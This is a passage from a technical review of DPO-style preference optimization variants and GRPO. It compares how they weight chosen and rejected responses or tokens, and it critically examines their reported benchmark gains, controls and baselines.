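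Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for one epoch with each method, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They list β = 0.1 for every DPO-based method in the table except TIS-DPO and AAO, for which they give no value. The average covers eleven benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

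| Method | Average | BBH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.86 | 44.40 | 20.30 | 31.47 | 66.75 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 45.45 | 21.36 | 33.26 | 66.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 45.33 | 21.88 | 34.08 | 67.70 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 45.13 | 21.24 | 31.55 | 67.63 |
| AAO | 40.52 | 44.87 | 20.92 | 30.88 | 67.09 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 49.81 | 24.78 | 29.76 | 67.92 |

GAW-PO has the highest average and the best score on eight of the eleven tests. Its lead over DPO is just under one point, and most of it comes from BBH and LiveCodeBench. It scores below the SFT checkpoint on GPQA.

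The comparison isn't fair, because GAW-PO used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and DPO used 2 × 10⁻⁶. A rate five times higher lets the model change much more in one epoch, so the token weights may not be the cause of GAW-PO's lead.

A second experiment used the higher learning rate for both methods and varied β from 0.2 down to 0.002. The two methods performed similarly at high values of β, which presumably include the 0.1 used in the main table. This suggests that the learning rate explains much of the lead in that table. DPO did best at about β = 0.02, where it was competitive with GAW-PO. At lower values, DPO deteriorated quickly, while GAW-PO kept improving and reached 47.82 at β = 0.002, higher than DPO at any β tested.

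A small β is a severe test for DPO because pairs remain active for much longer, while the optimizer largely compensates for the smaller gradients, so the steps don't shrink in proportion to β. At β = 0.002, the margin has to reach 1,000 before a pair's effect falls to a quarter of its initial strength, so most pairs will probably stay close to full strength over a full epoch. GAW-PO's resistance to this sustained pressure is the best-supported result in the study.

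It is less clear whether GAW-PO makes a better model than well-tuned DPO. *Olmo 3* reports scores for a DPO model trained from the same SFT checkpoint, and they average about 48.6 on the same eleven benchmarks, slightly above GAW-PO's best result. The SFT checkpoint averages 40.6 in *Olmo 3*'s tests and 39.9 in Dutulescu and colleagues', so the two sets of scores are roughly comparable, although BBH differs by 6.6 points. The DPO result shows that training on this data can improve the model about as much without token-specific weights. The *Olmo 3* run used the full dataset and a length-normalized loss, however, so plain DPO might not win under equal conditions.

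The DPO baseline's β may have hurt it more than its learning rate did. *WildTrace* (2026) describes DPO on the same checkpoint and dataset at an even lower rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, with β = 5. That β isn't directly comparable to one in plain DPO if the loss divides each shift by the response's length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also follows this convention for an earlier OLMo model. For two 300-token responses, β = 5 in the length-normalized loss equals about 0.017 in plain DPO, close to the 0.02 that worked best in the sweep and far below the 0.1 in the main table.

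### Uniform and random weights

GAW-PO reduces the penalty on every rejected token, so its stability could come from the smaller penalties alone. To test this, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls at β = 0.002. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The table also includes a variant of GAW-PO that sorts the chosen responses' gradients into two clusters and uses each cluster's average instead of the single dataset direction.

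| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Two clusters | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven | 47.82 | 46.60 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.35 | 63.01 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| Average of the other ten | 45.07 | 44.96 | 44.07 | 43.51 |
| BBH | 67.79 | 67.24 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| MMLU | 69.98 | 69.79 | 68.03 | 67.86 |
| MATH | 76.63 | 76.81 | 76.71 | 76.61 |

Uniform weights were enough to prevent plain DPO's collapse at this setting. They also beat GAW-PO's result in the main table by almost four points, so the choice of β and a smaller penalty mattered more than which tokens were protected.

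Without HumanEval+, GAW-PO's lead over uniform weights shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. The two-cluster variant, which also bases its weights on gradient alignment, did about as well as GAW-PO on most other tests but scored only 63 on HumanEval+, nearly the same as uniform weights. Variants with four and eight clusters scored above 75. A score that changes by 12 points after a small change to the method is weak evidence about which tokens to protect. The model may, for example, have switched to an answer format that the test doesn't score correctly.

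The results on BBH and MMLU are more convincing. Both gradient-based versions beat uniform weights by more than two points on BBH and by almost two on MMLU. The weights made little difference on mathematics. The reported standard deviations are small, but they may reflect variation between test runs, because the SFT checkpoint has them too and it is a single model. New training runs could differ by more.

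One-sided weights also add an SFT-like push on the chosen response, including the shared prefix, and all three runs have it. A control without that push would multiply both sides by 0.489 and have the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \cdot 0.489\,\Delta\right)$$

which is plain DPO with β reduced from 0.002 to about 0.001. DPO had already collapsed at 0.002, so this control would presumably collapse as well. What stabilizes training is therefore probably the imbalance between the upward and downward pushes, not the smaller penalty on its own. Plain DPO with an added SFT term creates a similar imbalance without any token gradients, and it would make a better control than uniform weights for judging whether GAW-PO is worth its cost.

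Other methods have similar controls. The next table compares each method's own weights with equal and random ones. The TI-DPO figures are averages of six category scores, and the equal-weight result for AAO comes from plain DPO.

| Method and measure | Own weights | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO, safe responses (Llama-2-7B) | 96.7% | 74.9% | 21% |
| TI-DPO, average score (Llama-3.2-3B) | 60.7 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
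| AAO, AlpacaEval 2 (Llama-3.1-8B base model) | 28.36% | 22.45% | 19.07% |
| GAW-PO, average at β = 0.002 (Olmo 3 7B) | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Random weights did worst each time, so it matters which tokens get more weight. The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare because some of the random weights may have been negative. Liu and colleagues say their random weights were between −0.5 and 1.5, the limits of the clamp. If they used those numbers directly, about a quarter of the weights were negative. Negative weights reward bad tokens in rejected responses and penalize good ones in chosen responses, which would explain why only 21% of the model's responses were safe, far fewer than under plain DPO.

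TI-DPO also has a loss that requires the model's new responses to be closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Removing this loss lowered the average score from 60.7 to 58.3, so TI-DPO's overall results don't show the effect of its weights alone. With both components, TI-DPO averaged 62.3 on six benchmarks across three models, against 57.7 for DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues left this loss out, and their version of TI-DPO scored slightly below DPO.

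### Two results for AAO

AAO looks much better in Li and colleagues' experiments than in Dutulescu and colleagues' replication. In the original experiments, all four models scored higher with AAO than with DPO on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, AAO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, AAO |
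|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 22.45 | 28.36 | 26.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 45.87 | 48.11 | 29.6 | 42.7 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 20.45 | 25.01 | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 32.62 | 36.66 | 17.0 | 24.2 |

In the replication, AAO averaged 40.52, half a point below DPO and only 0.66 above the SFT checkpoint.

The two versions probably weren't the same method. Li and colleagues' loss has two added terms. One makes the weighted embeddings of the two responses less similar, and the other raises the log-probability of the chosen response:

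$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})\right]$$

The second term is SFT on the chosen response. Unlike DPO's upward push, it doesn't fade as the margin grows, and it also applies to shared words that AAO's weights remove from the preference loss. It could also be very strong. If it is added to the loss unscaled and β is 0.1, it pushes each chosen token up with a coefficient of 1, compared with 0.05 for plain DPO at the start of training. Li and colleagues got their best results with both added terms.

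Dutulescu and colleagues fixed the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.3 instead of learning them, and they mention neither added term in their settings for AAO. If they left the terms out, their result tests the weights more fairly but doesn't test the full method. The gap between the two studies would then suggest that the SFT term, rather than the lower weight on shared words, produced much of AAO's original gain. The choice of tests may also explain the gap. Li and colleagues had GPT models judge open-ended answers, while Dutulescu and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, and a method can improve the style of a response without improving its mathematics.

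### Effects on factual recall

Dutulescu and colleagues propose GAW-PO partly because rejected responses contain valid facts, but their benchmarks are a weak test of whether the model retains those facts. Seven of the eleven benchmarks test mathematics or code. The two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, are multiple-choice, so they can miss a decline in the model's ability to recall facts without seeing answer options. GAW-PO's gain on MMLU is encouraging, but it could also come from better reasoning, because the model works through each question before answering.

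*Olmo 3*'s test suite includes a more direct measure, PopQA, which asks short factual questions without answer options. GAW-PO's evaluation left it out. In the Olmo developers' runs, DPO raised PopQA scores from 16.5 to 20.7 for the 7B model and from 23.7 to 28.5 for the 32B model. Penalizing whole responses from this dataset therefore didn't reduce factual recall overall. The models may still have become worse at recalling individual facts from the rejected responses, since a gain on thousands of other questions would hide the loss.

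The other methods' results don't fill this gap. Liu and colleagues tested safety, helpfulness and summaries, and Li and colleagues tested safety and open-ended requests. TI-DPO scored 70.0 on MMLU against 65.3 for DPO, but its extra loss contributed to that score. Christopoulou and colleagues tested a small model on difficult knowledge questions after training it on HH-RLHF. On a scale that subtracts the score expected from guessing, SparsePO and DPO both scored 0 on GPQA and between 1 and 1.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These scores are too low to show whether a method protects knowledge.

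GAW-PO's saved token weights would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could collect correct facts from the rejected responses, sort them by the weights of their tokens, and question the model about them before and after training. They would then repeat the test on the model trained with uniform weights. If gradient alignment protects facts, the GAW-PO model should retain more of the low-weight facts than the uniform-weight model, and about as many of the facts with weights near 0.489.

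## Limiting the penalty on the whole response

Developers who have no token labels can still change how strongly the loss pushes on each response as a whole. With *g_w* and *g_l* again as the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, a training step moves the parameters along

$$a\,g_w - b\,g_l$$

Plain DPO sets both weights to 1. In the Donne pair, the wrong title and the accurate quotation about the continent both appear only in the rejected response, so both have the coefficient −*b*. A remedy of this kind therefore weakens the penalty on the quotation and the error equally.

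Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, a different group from the *Knowing but Not Saying* researchers, worked out which ratios of *a* to *b* are safe. If the gradients have a positive cosine similarity ρ, the chosen response doesn't lose probability and the rejected one doesn't gain any as long as

$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{a}{b} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}$$

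They call this range the disentanglement band. In the earlier example with two parameters, the gradients were (3, 1) and (5, 0), so the band runs from 1.50 to 1.67. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both responses lose probability. At ratios above the band, both gain. The band shrinks to a single point as ρ approaches 1, so there is almost no safe range of ratios for near-identical pairs.

### Holding up the chosen response

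Pal and colleagues, who warned early about near-identical pairs in *Smaug*, also proposed a remedy called DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta - \lambda \max(0, -s(y_w))\big)\Big)\right]$$

This is plain DPO while the chosen response's probability is at or above its starting value. If the probability drops below that value, *a* rises to 1 + λ, which is 6 with the λ = 5 that Pal and colleagues used.

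DPO-Positive's penalty depends on the chosen response's total log-probability, so it may not prevent a loss in one part of the text. In the earlier table of shifts for the Donne pair, the log-probability of the prefix "John Donne wrote it in" fell by 1 and that of the rest of the chosen response rose by 1. The total didn't change, so the penalty would have been zero.

DPO-Positive can also increase the penalty on the quotation. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 4 and the rejected one's by 24. DPO's margin Δ is then 20, and at β = 0.1 the factor σ(−βΔ) is 0.12. DPO-Positive subtracts 5 × 4 = 20 from the margin, which returns the factor to 0.5. Every token in the rejected response then gets about four times the penalty it would under plain DPO.

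A simpler method adds an SFT term for the chosen response, with a weight α:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

The coefficient on the chosen response becomes βσ(−βΔ) + α, while the coefficient on the rejected response stays at βσ(−βΔ). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that α is added because DPO can teach a model to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning without teaching it to write correct reasoning.

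*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applied this loss over several rounds. In each round, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on pairs of winning and losing solutions. The resulting model started the next round. Llama-2-70B-Chat's score rose from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K. An earlier version of the paper also reports gains on two other tests: the MATH score went from 12.5% to 20.8%, and the ARC-Challenge score rose by 8.9 points to 86.7%. Pang and colleagues call the added term crucial, but these gains also include the effect of new data in each round.

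The right value of α depends on whether the code sums the SFT term over tokens or averages it. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, a summed term, as in AAO's loss, dominates from the first step. Averaged over a 300-token response, the term adds only about 0.003 per token, against 0.05 from DPO at the start, so DPO dominates until its own gradient has shrunk.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) give an example of the SFT term dominating. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable. With the SFT term at α = 1, the probability of the chosen responses approached 1, and the model ended up almost as far from the reference model as under DPO. When asked to solve *X*² + 3 = 12, it wrote a long chain of meaningless fractions.

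Keeping the probability of chosen responses from falling can hurt performance even in normal training. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) adjusted each DPO update so that it raised the probability of the chosen response while lowering that of the rejected one or leaving it unchanged. They trained Mistral-7B on two instruction datasets. The adjusted method ranked above DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks, although the ranks don't indicate by how much. On Arena-Hard, it scored 19.6% with the first dataset and 24.0% with the second, compared with 23.4% and 30.0% for DPO at its best β. Won and colleagues suggest that models do better on open-ended tasks when they spread probability over more answers, and better on factual questions when they concentrate it.

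In the Donne pair, an SFT term raises the probability of the shared prefix and, after the right title, the probability of "He was Dean of St Paul's." It helps the quotation only indirectly, by making the margin grow faster so that the pair's penalties fade sooner. The term also reinforces any error or unfamiliar fact in the chosen response.

### Limiting the rejected response's term

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture. A share κ comes from the model in training and the rest from the reference model:

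$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(s(y_w) - \log(\kappa\, e^{s(y_l)} + 1 - \kappa)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The reference model's share never changes, so lowering the rejected response can reduce the loss only so far. The chosen response keeps a weight of 1, and the rejected one gets

$$b = \frac{\kappa\, e^{s(y_l)}}{\kappa\, e^{s(y_l)} + 1 - \kappa}$$

At κ = 0.5, the value that worked best, *b* starts at 0.5. It drops to 0.12 once the log-probability of the whole rejected response has fallen by 2, and to 0.007 once it has fallen by 5. From then on, training is close to SFT on the chosen response, but it pushes that response's probability up less strongly as the response becomes more likely.

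Whether such a small fall is enough depends on which words it comes from. If all 5 units in the Donne pair come from the wrong title, the title becomes about 150 times less likely, and the penalty on the quotation stops almost at once. If the fall is spread evenly over the 25 words, the three words of the title lose only 0.6 units in total, and the error remains.

Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least 1 − κ of its starting probability, which is half when κ = 0.5. The proof covers a single pair and assumes that every step lowers the loss. Like DPO-Positive's penalty, the guarantee applies to the whole response, not to each fact in it.

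They justify the bound partly with *InfoPO*'s argument that the rejected response's gradient explodes as its probability approaches zero. *SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar imbalance as the reason for another whole-response variant. But DPO gives the two log-probabilities equal coefficients throughout, so the bound mainly ends the penalty early.

In their main experiments, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. The GSM8K scores come from models trained separately on reasoning data.

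| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO plus SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scores highest in every column, but chance could explain the margins. IFEval has 541 prompts, so these scores have a standard error of between 1.5 and 2 points, and the researchers ran each configuration once.

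DPO-Shift, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, introduced, multiplies the rejected response's shift by a number *f* between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - f\,\beta\, s(y_l)\big)\right]$$

DPO-Shift uses the weights *a* = 1 and *b* = *f*, so the uniform-weight control in the GAW-PO experiments was DPO-Shift with *f* = 0.489. The shared prefix gets a net upward push of 1 − *f*, and everything found only in the rejected response keeps a fraction *f* of its penalty. Yang and colleagues quote an UltraFeedback pair in which "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" is preferred to "Dan got coke out of the cooler". At *f* = 0.95, the second answer still gets 95% of DPO's penalty, although it is just as correct.

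DPO-Shift trades some of the margin for a higher probability of the chosen response. In the two-parameter example, DPO widens the margin by 5 per step, while DPO-Shift widens it by 4.5 at *f* = 0.95, by 1.5 at 0.65, and not at all at 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with a DPO step, the change in the chosen response's probability has the same sign as *g_w* · *g_l*, and the change in the margin has the same sign as *g_w* · *g_l* − ‖*g_l*‖². For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the first quantity was positive in 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative in 81.7%. A smaller *f* therefore usually leaves the chosen response more probable, and the margin smaller, than DPO would.

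The same trade-off appeared after full training runs. As *f* fell from 0.95 to 0.5, the trained Llama model gave a positive margin to fewer test pairs. At 0.9 and 0.95, the share of pairs with a positive margin was almost as high as under DPO. The next table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
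| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| Plain DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |

A low *f* clearly lowers scores. The gains over DPO are less certain, because Llama's score changes by 0.3 between *f* = 0.9 and 0.95, which is more than its largest gain over DPO.

Small changes in *f* had large effects on probability. Perplexity on the chosen responses in the test set was 19.0 after DPO but 4.5 with *f* = 0.95, which makes each token about four times as likely on average. When Yang and colleagues set *f* to 1.05, the Llama model soon produced unreadable text. Like the uniform-weight control, DPO-Shift at *f* = 0.95 amounts to DPO plus some SFT on the chosen response. At 1.05, the added SFT term is small and has the opposite sign, so it pushes the model away from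 well-formed text in every pair.

### Rebalancing the updates during training

A fixed weight can't suit every pair or every stage of training. Reward calibration, the method of Chen and colleagues, adjusts both weights as training proceeds, aiming for the middle of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale, where *a*/*b* equals ‖*g_l*‖/‖*g_w*‖. For DPO, the calibrated weights are

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}}, \qquad b = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert}{\lVert g_l\rVert}}$$

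The method rescales only the gradients, so the loss keeps the same value. To save time, it estimates the gradients' lengths from the output layer or the last trainable layers and smooths the ratio over many steps. Because of the smoothing, an individual pair can still fall outside its band. Training Mistral-7B with the method took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

Calibration raises the probability of a shared prefix when the rejected response has the larger gradient norm, and lowers it when the chosen response does. Longer responses tend to have larger gradient norms, so a long chosen response could lower the probability of "John Donne", as it can under length normalization.

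Chen and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table shows average scores on a set of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics benchmarks. They tested Pythia on fewer benchmarks than the other two models.

| Model | DPO | DPO with calibration | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 26.91 | 28.4 to 29.0 | n/a |
| Mistral-7B | 24.26 | 36.44 | 36.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.80 | 45.28 | 45.52 |

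The 12-point gain on Mistral mostly reflects a failed baseline. Plain DPO scored 22.70% on ARC, about what guessing would give, while nearly every other method scored about 60% without calibration. The DPO model also had exactly the same scores on ARC and two other tests as a model trained with DDRO, another preference loss, which suggests that both models always picked the same answer option. Yet the DPO model still solved 37.60% of GSM8K problems, as many as the models that scored normally on ARC. Calibration may have prevented a real collapse, but a fault in the evaluation could also explain part of this pattern. Where DPO trained normally, as with Qwen, the gain was half a point.

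### The Donne pair under each method

The next table gives the starting weights relative to DPO's. The weights for DPO-Positive apply once the chosen response has fallen below its starting probability. The SFT term is summed over tokens, with β = 0.1 and α = 1. The last two columns apply the weights to the two-parameter example, which also provides the gradient lengths used for calibration.

| Method | Chosen weight | Rejected weight (wrong title and quotation) | Net push on shared prefix | Change in chosen response | Change in rejected response |
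|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 6 | 1 | +5 | +45 | +65 |
| DPO plus SFT term | 21 | 1 | +20 | +195 | +290 |
| Bounded-DPO, κ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −4.25 | −8.75 |
| Reward calibration | 1.26 | 0.80 | +0.46 | +0.65 | −1.02 |

Only calibration moves both responses in the intended direction here, because the gradients are so similar that the band is very narrow. If the gradients were less similar, several of the other settings would work too. The quotation still receives the full penalty in the first three rows and at least half of it in the others.

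### A larger β, a lower learning rate or fewer steps

Before changing the loss, a developer can reduce how far training pushes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses apart. For example, if β is raised from 0.1 to 0.5, a pair's effect falls to a quarter of its initial size at a margin of 4 instead of 20. At a margin of 4, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is already about 55 times what it was at the start.

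However, β limits the gap, not the chosen response's own probability. A chosen response that falls by 10 while the rejected one falls by 14 also has a margin of 4. A larger β can also reduce performance. In Won and colleagues' experiments, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the Arena-Hard score from 23.4% to 18.5% on one dataset but raised it from 27.7% to 30.0% on the other. Lowering β to 0.02 reduced performance on both datasets, and in the GAW-PO experiments DPO's performance deteriorated quickly when β was below 0.02.

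The learning rate can matter more than the choice of loss. In Cho and colleagues' 100-epoch run, which used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, DPO left the small Qwen model repeating one line of algebra. The run covered only about as many examples as a single pass through the full dataset, though it repeated the same ones. In the main experiments, with learning rates 50 to 100 times lower, plain DPO improved the same model's IFEval score from 23.03 to 25.25. Yamamoto and Kawahara's results on long stories also fit this pattern, since gentler settings avoided the loss of accuracy.

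Stopping early requires no extra training if the developer saves checkpoints. It works best when the chosen response's probability rises before it falls, as in the bag-of-words example. But Chen and colleagues found that some runs began to preserve the chosen response only after an initial phase, so the first checkpoint isn't always the safest.

These measures are enough if some checkpoint has corrected most of the targeted errors while true answers remain more probable than false ones on direct questions. This is most likely when the rejected responses come from the model itself and the tasks have many good answers, and less likely when the pairs are nearly identical or some facts appear only in rejected responses. A larger β, a lower learning rate and an earlier stop still give the wrong title and the quotation the same coefficient. If the probabilities of both fall together at every setting,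 gentler training preserves the quotation only by preserving the wrong title too.

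## Correct steps in failed attempts during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training instead of learning from fixed pairs. For mathematics and code, a program usually checks only the final result. If an answer goes wrong in its last line, the whole answer fails, including the correct steps. Training also reinforces any false statements in an answer that happens to succeed.

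### One penalty for the whole answer

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for this kind of training. The model samples a group of answers to each question, often eight, and a checker gives each answer a reward *r*, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage *A* compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

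Apart from a clipping rule that limits how far each token's probability can move in one round, the update follows

$$\sum_{i} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO gives credit to whole answers without dividing it among their tokens.

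Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards this amounts to preference optimization between two groups of answers. If a share *p* of the answers is right, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each failed answer |
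|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a lone failure gets a large penalty. When a model solves a problem seven times out of eight, its one failed answer is likely to contain many correct steps, and those steps get the largest penalty in the table. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

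### Openings that several answers share

The net-push rule also applies to groups. When several answers begin with the same words, the net push on those words is the sum of the answers' advantages. If every answer in the group shares the opening, the sum is zero. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) works through this cancellation for two answers to a school mathematics problem. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's terms by its length, which breaks the cancellation, as dividing by length also does in SimPO. Many current implementations preserve the cancellation by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

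When only some of the answers share an opening, training can make that opening more or less likely. Suppose the model answers the pen problem eight times and gets four right, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Three answers begin with "12 ÷ 3 = 4, so Maya buys 4 packs", and one of the three is right. The net push on this correct step is 1 − 2 = −1, which makes it less likely.

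*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that GRPO in effect scores a shared opening by the average reward of the answers that begin with it. In one of the paper's examples, six answers have an average reward of 0.42. Three of them share an opening and have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. GRPO therefore lowers the probability of the opening, even though the best answer in the group begins with it.

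Such overlaps are common. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of six answers, only 12 of 6,700 groups had none. However, two answers count as overlapping if they start with the same few words, so this figure doesn't show how often answers share whole reasoning steps.

Lowering the probability of a correct step isn't necessarily a mistake. If the model usually fails after working out the number of packs, it may do better with another approach. Phi-4's pivotal tokens follow the same logic. But three answers are a small sample. Even if this opening leads to the right answer half the time, there is a 50% chance that at least two of the three will fail.

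### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues tested whether the penalties on failed answers also keep down the probability of correct ones. They sampled eight answers per question from three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and kept only questions with both correct and failed answers. For each question, they made a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and reset the model. They repeated the test with negative advantages set to zero, which removes the penalties.

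Under GRPO, the correct answers to many questions gained little probability, and in a DeepSeek model a significant portion lost some. Without the penalties, the gains were much larger, several times as large on many of the worst-affected questions. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement (LLD). It occurs when a correct answer *y*⁺ satisfies

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

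for a small ε that is zero or positive. Ordinary likelihood displacement requires a fall, while LLD also includes a rise that is too small.

On the worst-affected questions, the failed answers were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. But penalties weren't always the cause. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correct answers to some questions gained less probability without penalties than with them.

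To explain LLD, Deng and colleagues extended the theory behind the CHES score to groups. The proof assumes that all answers start with different tokens, which is rarely true, but the resulting score still had some predictive value. Six of the ten questions it ranked most at risk in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were among the ten worst affected, compared with about two expected by chance.

### Sparing the tokens that correct answers need

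In one of their examples, the question is how many numbers below 30 are both odd and prime, and the answer is nine. A failed answer lists all ten primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it leaves out 29 and counts eight. The penalized tokens that do the most harm include "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which come from correct steps and which a correct answer needs for the same reasoning.

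Deng and colleagues' remedy, the negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in a failed answer by its effect on all the correct answers in the group:

$$\text{NTHR}(k') = \sum_{i} \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,(h_{i,k} \cdot h_{k'})$$

Here *k*′ is the token in the failed answer, *i* runs over the correct answers and *k* over their tokens, *h* is a hidden embedding, and α measures how similar the prediction errors at *k* and *k*′ are. A high score means that penalizing *k*′ would make the correct answers less likely.

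To set the threshold, the method computes the same kind of score for tokens in the correct answers, averages it within each answer, and takes the lowest average. If three correct answers average 15, 12 and 9, the threshold is 9. A token in the failed answer with a score of 14 then gets a reduced penalty, while one with a score of 3 gets the full penalty.

In the single-update test, removing the penalty on the selected tokens made the correct answers gain more on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. In full training runs, the method multiplies the penalty on the selected tokens by 2|0.5 − *p*|, where *p* is the fraction of answers in the group that are right. This removes the penalty when half the answers are right but leaves three quarters of it when seven out of eight are right, so the method protects the selected tokens only weakly in the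 groups where each failed answer gets the heaviest penalty.

Like GAW-PO, NTHR measures agreement with good answers rather than whether a step is correct, so it does not protect a valid step that has nothing in common with the correct answers in the group.

### Gains that depend on a few problems

The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests. All models trained on the MATH dataset except in the second row, where the training problems were harder.

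| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder problems | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

NTHR has the higher average in every row, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the AMC set only 40, and each test counts for a fifth of the average. For Qwen2.5-3B, NTHR solved one more AIME problem and five more AMC problems than GRPO. Those six problems add 3.2 points to the average, more than the total gain of 2.4. On the three larger tests combined, NTHR did slightly worse, mainly because its score on OlympiadBench fell from 29.9 to 26.8. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a single AIME problem accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain.

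The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each problem got only one answer. Scores on small tests therefore depend on a few problems that the model narrowly gets right or wrong. A single answer also can't show whether the model still finds other correct solutions when it samples.

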